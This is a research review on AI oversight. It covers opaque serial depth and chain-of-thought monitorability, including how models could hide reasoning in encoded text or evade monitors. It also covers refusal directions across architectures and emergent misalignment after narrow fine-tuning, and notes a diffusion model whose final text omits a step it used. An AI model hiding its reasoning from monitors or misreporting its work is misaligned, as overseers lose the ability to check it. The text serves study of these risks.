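*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. The method breaks a model's computation into basic operations with at most two inputs each. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence between two points people can read, such as two tokens. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together.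 Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

For a transformer with L layers, an internal width of d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. The table shows what happens if the model then reasons for 1,000 steps.

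| Design | Longest chain in total | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, one written token per step | about 2.6 million | 2,624 |
| Latent-reasoning model, no written tokens | about 2.6 million | about 2.6 million |

Both designs do the same amount of serial computation, but the standard transformer produces text 1,000 times along the way. A looped transformer that ran all its layers four times per token would have an opaque depth of about 10,500, between those of the other two designs.

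State-space models also carry information forward without writing it, so one might expect them to resemble the latent-reasoning model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate for recurrent networks does grow in proportion to the length of the text. But Sheffield and colleagues place Mamba only moderately above a transformer, because a computer can merge two of its state updates into one:

h₂ = Ā₂Ā₁h₀ + (Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂)

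Merging two updates produces another update of the same form, so merging can continue in pairs. A layer can therefore process 1,024 updates in about ten rounds instead of 1,024. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function to its memory at every token, so its updates can't be merged this way.

### Measured depths

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the opaque depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 with 27 billion. This bound grew 2.6-fold while size grew 27-fold. The true depth could be lower, because a better arrangement of the same computation could be shallower. Sheffield and colleagues lower the bound for the smallest model to 1,954, partly by allowing more powerful basic operations, so only figures from the same method are comparable.

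Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that MoEs are shallower than dense models. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for an MoE with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But they evaluated the MoE on a text of 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, and the two designs differ in other ways. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later used the same calculator and found that the MoE version of Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, was deeper (21,235) than the 31-billion-parameter version (13,750), so having experts doesn't guarantee a low depth.

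Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models rises roughly with the fourth root of their active parameter count. They project that depth will double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A switch to latent reasoning could suddenly increase depth by much more.

The measure has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets about 12,200 steps of depth from a repeated normalization that acts on 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues agree that these steps could not support hidden reasoning and should not count.

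A larger problem is deciding what people can read, which can change the bound on DiffusionGemma's depth by a factor of 26. This variant of the Gemma 4 MoE writes a block of text by repeatedly revising all its tokens. Between revisions, it passes on the current draft and a list of internal numbers for each position. Its depth is at most 608,016 (28.6 times that of Gemma 4) if those lists are unreadable, and at most 23,571 (1.1 times) if they are readable. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

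To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues limited each list to a mixture of the tokens with a predicted probability above 3%. Scores in coding, mathematics and science did not fall. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. Monitors reading the output did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

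Yet readable states do not always make the reasoning easy to follow. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers and then replaced it, so the finished text lacked a step the calculation needed. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on design choices that keep the internal lists close to ordinary tokens. Heavy reinforcement learning could make such lists less readable in future models.

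### The incentive to give up text

Sparse models are easier to read but need more compute. For models that reason in visible text, the danger is that a less legible design may be more capable. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model that still writes tokens but also feeds its final internal activity back into the first layer at each step. It matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and often wrote shorter reasoning. The feedback added less than 1% overhead to generating each token.

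Training took more compute per batch, because some batches needed more than one pass through the network. In one schedule that Wang and colleagues tested, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, for an average of 1.28. The extra compute offsets part of the saving in data.

Wang and colleagues point out that feedback does not change how the total depth of generation grows, but Sheffield and colleagues still count the design as highly opaque. Both can be true because a standard transformer does as much serial computation but has to pass it through text.

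### Does the text reflect the computation?

A model's visible reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can be unfaithful in this way, so forcing a model to write more would not necessarily make it more transparent.

The usual reply is that text matters most when the model needs it as working memory. A model can invent a justification for an answer it could compute in one pass, but when a task is too long for that, some of the real intermediate results have to appear in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to do these tasks without a monitor noticing what they were doing.

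The reply is convincing only for such tasks. A flattering answer or a simple lie may need little serial computation, so low opaque depth offers little protection against either. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text could carry information in a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in theory hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to evade monitors. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so that developers could calculate it before training, so it does not detect this and stays low even if training turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

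Paraphrasing a model's reasoning as it works is one way to check for a code. If the model still performs as well, it probably does not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues report mixed evidence. Rewording can moderately reduce the performance of models that have had no practice with it. But in tests for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on either original or paraphrased reasoning, and the two versions performed similarly.

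### GPT-6 Astra

The debate became more urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, and wrote that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited the extent of the recurrence. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Pachocki said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

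Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The model card reports a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra could evade monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

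It is unclear how much of the decrease comes from architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra is also much better than Sol at doing tasks without a chain of thought and at controlling what it writes, and the two models are not matched in capability. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, far less than the thousandfold difference in the worked comparison. Either a modest increase in depth matters a good deal, or changes in training and capability caused much of the decrease.

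## Does safety training work the same way in every architecture?

If safety training relied on attention, it might take a different form in a state-space model or be easier to undo in one architecture than in another. Most of the evidence comes from released models, which, like Astra and Sol, differ in both training and architecture.

### The refusal direction without attention

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a transformer's residual stream governs whether it refuses a request. Researchers estimate this refusal direction as they do other steering vectors, here from the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

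u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Adding the direction u to a model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse. Some safety tools detect and block harmful requests by reading or strengthening this direction, so it matters whether a model without attention also has such a direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for it in the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. Their reference models were the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They ran a transformer and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts, recorded the activations X_s and X_t, and found the rotation R that best lines up the two sets:

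R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

An unrestricted linear map could stretch and combine dimensions to produce Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction from unrelated activity in the transformer. A rotation is more constrained because it preserves all lengths and angles, but in 4,096 dimensions it still has more than eight million free parameters. A good fit on the prompts used to find the rotation is therefore weak evidence, and the result depends on how well it fits prompts the researchers held back.

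The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts from the transformer's activations, then rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On easy tests, the rotated classifier and Falcon-Mamba's own classifier both scored 1.00, so these tests could not show a difference between them. When the researchers held out the hardest category of prompts, the rotated classifier scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with a different prompt for each model, the score fell to 0.33.

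Over eight held-out categories, the two detectors averaged 0.95 each, and their scores were lower on the same categories (correlation 0.99). The detector also worked on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, though the reported scores there are at the ceiling. Intervening on the rotated direction in Falcon-Mamba also changed refusals, about as much as intervening on the model's own direction and far more than intervening on a random one. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, and in Zamba2 it was clear only in the Mamba layers.

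These models come from different developers, and nobody matched them for capability. That would be a serious problem if the models had differed, but it matters less because they were alike despite different training. Some of the similarity could still come from developers using similar safety data.

Part of the similarity between architectures probably predates safety training. Bosco and Srinivasan could also detect harmful prompts from the internal states of five base Mamba models, with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, at an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. These models had only learned to predict text but already separated harmful requests from harmless ones, much as the convergence view would predict. Safety training may then only need to teach a model to refuse requests it already represents as harmful.

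### Where to read the signal

The best place to estimate the refusal direction depends on the architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable direction from the output of the attention block in a transformer and the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba, before that output joins the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream made the models produce broken text at the strengths normally used, and worked only in a narrow range of lower strengths.

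A direction estimated from the fresh output worked about equally well whether it was added to that output or to the residual stream. An analyst who estimated the direction from Falcon-Mamba's residual stream might wrongly conclude that the model has no usable refusal direction. Similarly, an analyst who patched Mamba's induction layer one token too early would miss its memory.

In Falcon-Mamba, harm was easiest to detect from the block's output (AUROC 0.99) and from the step size Δ (0.95), which controls how strongly a token enters the state. The other input-dependent terms, B and C, gave 0.79 and 0.78, and a classifier using only surface features of the wording scored 0.54. Holding Δ constant left refusals unchanged, so developers could not control refusals through Δ, though they could still monitor it to detect harm. Jiang and Zhang found something similar in Mamba-2, where Δ helped to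 locate important heads but did not cause their effect.

A developer with a new architecture could save some work by taking a detector from an old one and rotating it to fit. When only a few labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba were available, the direction carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a held-out category, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from those few prompts alone. Both raised false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The layers and intervention strength still had to be chosen for each model, and an adjustment that helped Falcon-Mamba with role-play prompts failed in both RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

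### One kind of training, several internal results

Models of the same broad type can respond quite differently to the same safety training. *SEAL* (2026) describes a method that trains the shared experts of an MoE, which process every token whatever the router chooses. In four MoEs, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts with more than 96% accuracy at every layer, and the training changed the average by less than 0.2%. The rest of the representation changed by very different amounts:

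| Model | Similarity before and after training (CKA) | Overlap of safety neurons before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.45–0.47 |
| GLM | 0.38–0.66 | 0.59–0.79 |

*SEAL* attributes the larger changes to deeper networks that concentrate their safety encoding. Whatever the cause, knowing that a model is an MoE is not enough to predict how much safety training will change it.

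The training method also affects a model's refusal direction. Researchers used three methods, with matched data, to teach refusal to the base versions of three dense transformers, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Imitating good answers and learning from preferences produced similar refusal directions. Imitating answers with written-out reasoning produced a clearly different direction in all three models.

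### When narrow training spoils a model

Comparing safety training across architectures involves testing whether a model still refuses after fine-tuning, as well as whether it can learn to refuse. Developers and customers often fine-tune a finished model, which can damage behaviour they did not mean to change.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting scams to someone who wanted to make money, an effect they called emergent misalignment. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none after training on secure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also produced the effect in models without safety training, so it can't simply be safety training wearing off.

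The effect varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose one dense model in six showed the effect. If architecture made no difference, an MoE would still have a five-in-six chance of not showing it. One negative result would therefore raise the odds that MoEs are completely immune, rather than no different from dense models, by a factor of only 1.2.

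*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports fine-tuning three MoEs, GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, showed less misalignment. But with only three models, even a perfect match between the sparsity and misalignment rankings would occur by chance one time in six. The models also come from three developers, so the differences in misalignment may reflect how much effort each developer put into safety rather than sparsity. The abstract doesn't mention a dense model for comparison.

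GPT-4o is not a good dense control either, because OpenAI has not published its architecture and its predecessor, GPT-4, was reportedly an MoE. The best-known case of emergent misalignment may therefore have occurred in an MoE, even though MoEs are supposed to be resistant to it.

### Four dense models and their MoE counterparts

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) made the most direct comparison of dense models and MoEs. The researchers tried to match the models in each of four pairs on training data, training pipeline, release date and active parameters, then fine-tuned all eight on mathematics. This was not strictly a test of emergent misalignment, because the training examples were harmless and the only measure was how often a model complied with harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged the responses to 300 such requests.

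The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, after training on two datasets. GSM8K contains ordinary school word problems with worked solutions. In the other dataset, the researchers edited the reasoning to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, but kept the final answers correct.

| Dense model / MoE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, MoE | Shortcuts, dense | Shortcuts, MoE |
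|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 | −0.1 | +22.2 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini / Phi3.5-MoE | +5.8 | +0.7 | +21.3 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +11.3 | +14.2 | +7.7 | +36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +4.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that MoEs are less vulnerable, and on GSM8K the MoE did better in three of the four pairs. With the shortcut data it did better in only two, and the average increase was larger for the MoEs than for the dense models. That larger average is due to Mixtral; without the Mistral pair, the average increase would be about 15 points for the dense models and 10 for the MoEs.

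Some of these differences are small compared with the likely error. A compliance rate near 10%, measured on 300 requests, has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The Qwen gap on GSM8K is much larger than this sort of error, but the OLMo gap could easily be noise. The paper also gives Mixtral's increase on GSM8K as 14.2 points in one place and 16.6 in another. The pairs were not closely matched on active parameters either, since Mixtral uses 12 billion per token and Mistral-7B has 7 billion.

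The same paper contains a comparison that is closer to capability-matched, though its researchers did not present it as one. Before any fine-tuning, they tested four Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on. Three of them had nearly the same accuracy in mathematics:

| Model | Type | Mathematics | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 42.9% | 23.1% |
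| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 42.1% | 14.1% |

The MoE complied least often, but the gap between the two dense models was much larger than the gap between the MoE and the smaller dense model. With reasoning switched off, the MoE and the larger dense model, Qwen3-32B, complied at almost the same rate, 7.4% and 7.6%. Comparing the MoE only with Qwen3-32B, which is close to it in total size, would show a large advantage for the MoE with reasoning on and almost none with it off.

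### A hybrid MoE that barely changed

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano combines Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, and uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. In January 2026, two researchers gave it the insecure-code test. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code, updating all its parameters in some runs and training only a small set of added ones in others. They saved 34 checkpoints during training, then asked each checkpoint and the original model 24 questions, 50 times per question, and collected 42,000 answers in total.

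The rate of misaligned answers peaked at 0.6% (7 of 1,200) at the worst checkpoint, which puts the true rate for that checkpoint between about 0.3% and 1.2%. A small sample therefore can't plausibly explain the difference from GPT-4o's 20%. Qwen3-30B-A3B also reportedly stayed below 1% on such tests.

There were faint signs that full fine-tuning on insecure code had an effect. Afterward, 9 of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints, compared with none after training on secure code. All nine were responses to the same question, and eight used JSON, a structured data format. Some other harmful answers appeared about equally often after both kinds of training, so insecure code did not cause them.

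The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about architecture:

- Each condition had one seed, and a second run might have gone differently, as the copies of BERT did.
- A language model judged the answers from 9 checkpoints. For the other 26, the researchers searched for keywords and read answers by hand, which could miss subtler misalignment.
- They did not put a matched dense model through the same procedure.
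- Nemotron differs from GPT-4o in its safety training, its data, its size and its developer, as well as in having Mamba layers and experts.

Fine-tuning on insecure code may also be too weak a test to support a negative result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built other narrowly harmful datasets that produced emergent misalignment even in models with 0.5 billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model that stays aligned after training on insecure code might still become misaligned after training on one of those datasets.

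### Separate compartments?

The researchers who tested Nemotron suggest that experts act as compartments, so fine-tuning on code would mainly change the experts that handle code, not those that handle conversation and safety. A dense model has no such compartments, so a change made for code could affect everything else. They suggest the Mamba layers might also help, but an experiment with one hybrid MoE can't separate their effect from that of the experts.

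There is good evidence that experts specialise by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the neurons most associated with each subject in six MoEs. A tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of the top 1% of these neurons, compared with about 10% if they had been spread evenly. But compartments could protect a model only if its safety behaviour were also located in experts that code does not use.

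In at least one MoE, moral information is spread across nearly every expert. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of 16 layers and uses 8 per layer for each token. He trained a separate classifier on each expert's output to tell sentences with moral content from neutral ones, such as a report of a company's illegal dumping from a report of its quarterly earnings. Of the 1,024 classifiers, 1,020 were more than 75% accurate. The router's probability of choosing any given expert differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the two kinds of sentence. The even spread was present at the earliest checkpoint, after 0.4% of training, and persisted throughout.

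This weakens the simplest version of the compartment explanation but doesn't refute it. To collect the outputs, Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and fed the same input to all 64 experts. That input already contained the moral information, so an expert could pass it along without using it. OLMoE was also a base model, and safety training might concentrate refusals in particular experts even if moral information is present in all of them.

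Two studies of the experts' role in safety point in somewhat different directions:

- Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, compared how often each expert was active on paired inputs showing safe and unsafe behaviour. They used the experts that differed most to steer the model, which implies that some experts matter more than others.
- Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), found that Qwen3-30B-A3B sent harmful and harmless prompts to different mixtures of experts, but could not identify particular safety experts. Choosing experts at random cut refusals from 100% to 8.4%. Fang concludes that the router encodes the alignment, though random routing probably damages most of what a model can do.

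Emergent misalignment could also be weaker in MoEs for reasons that have nothing to do with compartments. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the effect by the way networks pack features together. If fine-tuning strengthens a feature with direction d₁ by an amount ε, it also strengthens any feature with direction d₂ by

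ε (d₁ · d₂)

A harmful feature whose direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the trained feature's direction gets 30% of the increase. This side effect would be smaller in MoEs if their features are less tightly packed, as they were in Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models.

A simpler explanation may be that each expert gets less training. In OLMoE, an average expert processes one token in eight, so 6,000 examples give it about as much training as 750 would give a dense layer. An MoE might show the same misalignment as a dense model if trained on more examples, and none of the comparisons above rules this out.

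### Is moral information in an MoE more fragile?

Reblitz-Richardson draws a more worrying conclusion from a comparison of OLMoE with the dense OLMo-2 1B. The two come from the same developer and have 16 layers each, with 1.3 billion active parameters in OLMoE and 1.5 billion in OLMo-2. Classifiers trained on whole layers detected moral content equally well in both, reaching 99.0% in the best layer. He then added random noise to the activations and recorded the critical noise, the lowest of five levels at which accuracy fell below 60%. It averaged 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in OLMo-2, a difference that the paper gives as 4.2-fold. (One of its figure captions has 5.1-fold.)

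The paper attributes the difference to "output dilution." An MoE layer averages the outputs of its active experts, and this average varied 74 times less from text to text than the output of the corresponding dense layer. The same amount of noise therefore obscures the MoE layer's output more easily.

But the noise was the same absolute size in both models, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose moral sentences give an average value of +m along the classifier's direction and neutral ones −m, with little other variation. With noise of standard deviation σ, the classifier is right with probability

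Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 60% when σ is about 3.9m. If we divide all the activations in the layer by four, m falls to a quarter and so does the critical noise. Yet the next layer normally rescales its input before using it, so the model could compute exactly the same thing as before.

The paper acknowledges that critical noise partly measures scale. It predicts that fine-tuning should disturb moral information more in MoEs than in dense models, because MoE outputs are so small that even a small parameter change would be large by comparison. The compartment explanation predicts the opposite.

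Nobody has yet tested this directly, but Yan and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained versions of nearly the same two models. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, harmful compliance changed by less than half a point in both. After fine-tuning on the shortcut data, it rose by 4.6 points in OLMoE and 0.3 in OLMo-2. The second result is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence because the test used only 300 requests and the models also differ in their training data and in how long they were trained. For now, 4.2 is best read as a difference in signal size, not as a measure of how easily fine-tuning would undo a model's alignment.

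### Safety rankings

Benchmarks cover far more models than any of these experiments do. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families and measured how often attacks drew an unsafe response. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, are all mixture-of-experts models that reason before they answer.

The full ranking does not consistently favour MoEs. The dense Gemma-3-27B is among the top five. It, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B are all safer than several large MoEs, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. Another MoE, GLM-4.5-Air, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model released a year earlier.

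Some of the models in the test share an architecture but differ in their later training. The table shows the proportion of unsafe responses on the SorryBench benchmark with reasoning switched on. One of the two attacks puts misleading text at the end of the user's prompt, and the other puts it at the start of the model's own response.

| Model | Type | Text in the prompt | Text in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
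| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | MoE | 2.0% | 15.2% |

The original Qwen3 MoE is about as safe as the dense Qwen3-8B. A later version with the same architecture and new post-training is 15 to 20 points safer. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of the MoE design on safety remains unclear, because developers' safety data and methods are not comparable. They found that reasoning ability and training mattered more than architecture or size.

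Later training can also make a model much less robust. Distillation from a stronger model raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-3.1-70B from 7.9% to 58.6%. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models and found a case in which distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. They attribute the drop to training the student only on the teacher's outputs, without correcting the student's own. No comparison of dense models with MoEs has produced a gap that large.

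### What a clean test would hold fixed

A convincing test would train a dense transformer, an MoE, a hybrid without experts and a hybrid with them. Nemotron has both experts and Mamba layers, and comparing these four designs would separate their effects.

| Hold fixed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and tokenizer | Released models differ in both |
| Capability on each relevant skill | An average can hide a weakness at recall or reasoning |
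| Safety-training data, with settings tuned for each design | Post-training has moved safety scores by 15 points or more within one architecture |
| How well each model learns the narrow task | Experts get less practice from the same number of examples |
| Questions and judge | A keyword search and a language model can give different rates |
| Number of seeds, including pretraining seeds | Repeating only the fine-tuning underestimates the variation |

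Matching capability would be the hardest of these. Jelassi and colleagues found that adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed keeps improving memorisation, but reasoning levels off. An MoE matched to a dense model on reasoning will therefore tend to know more, and one matched on knowledge will reason less well. Researchers would probably have to make both comparisons and check whether the safety results agree.

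The test should also include at least one model and dataset already known to produce emergent misalignment. If that model shows no misalignment, the procedure has failed, and the other negative results are uninformative. Comparing two designs would take about 16 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the spread between seeds. That many runs would be too expensive for models with 30 billion parameters, but Turner and colleagues got a clear effect at 0.5 billion, where the runs should be affordable.
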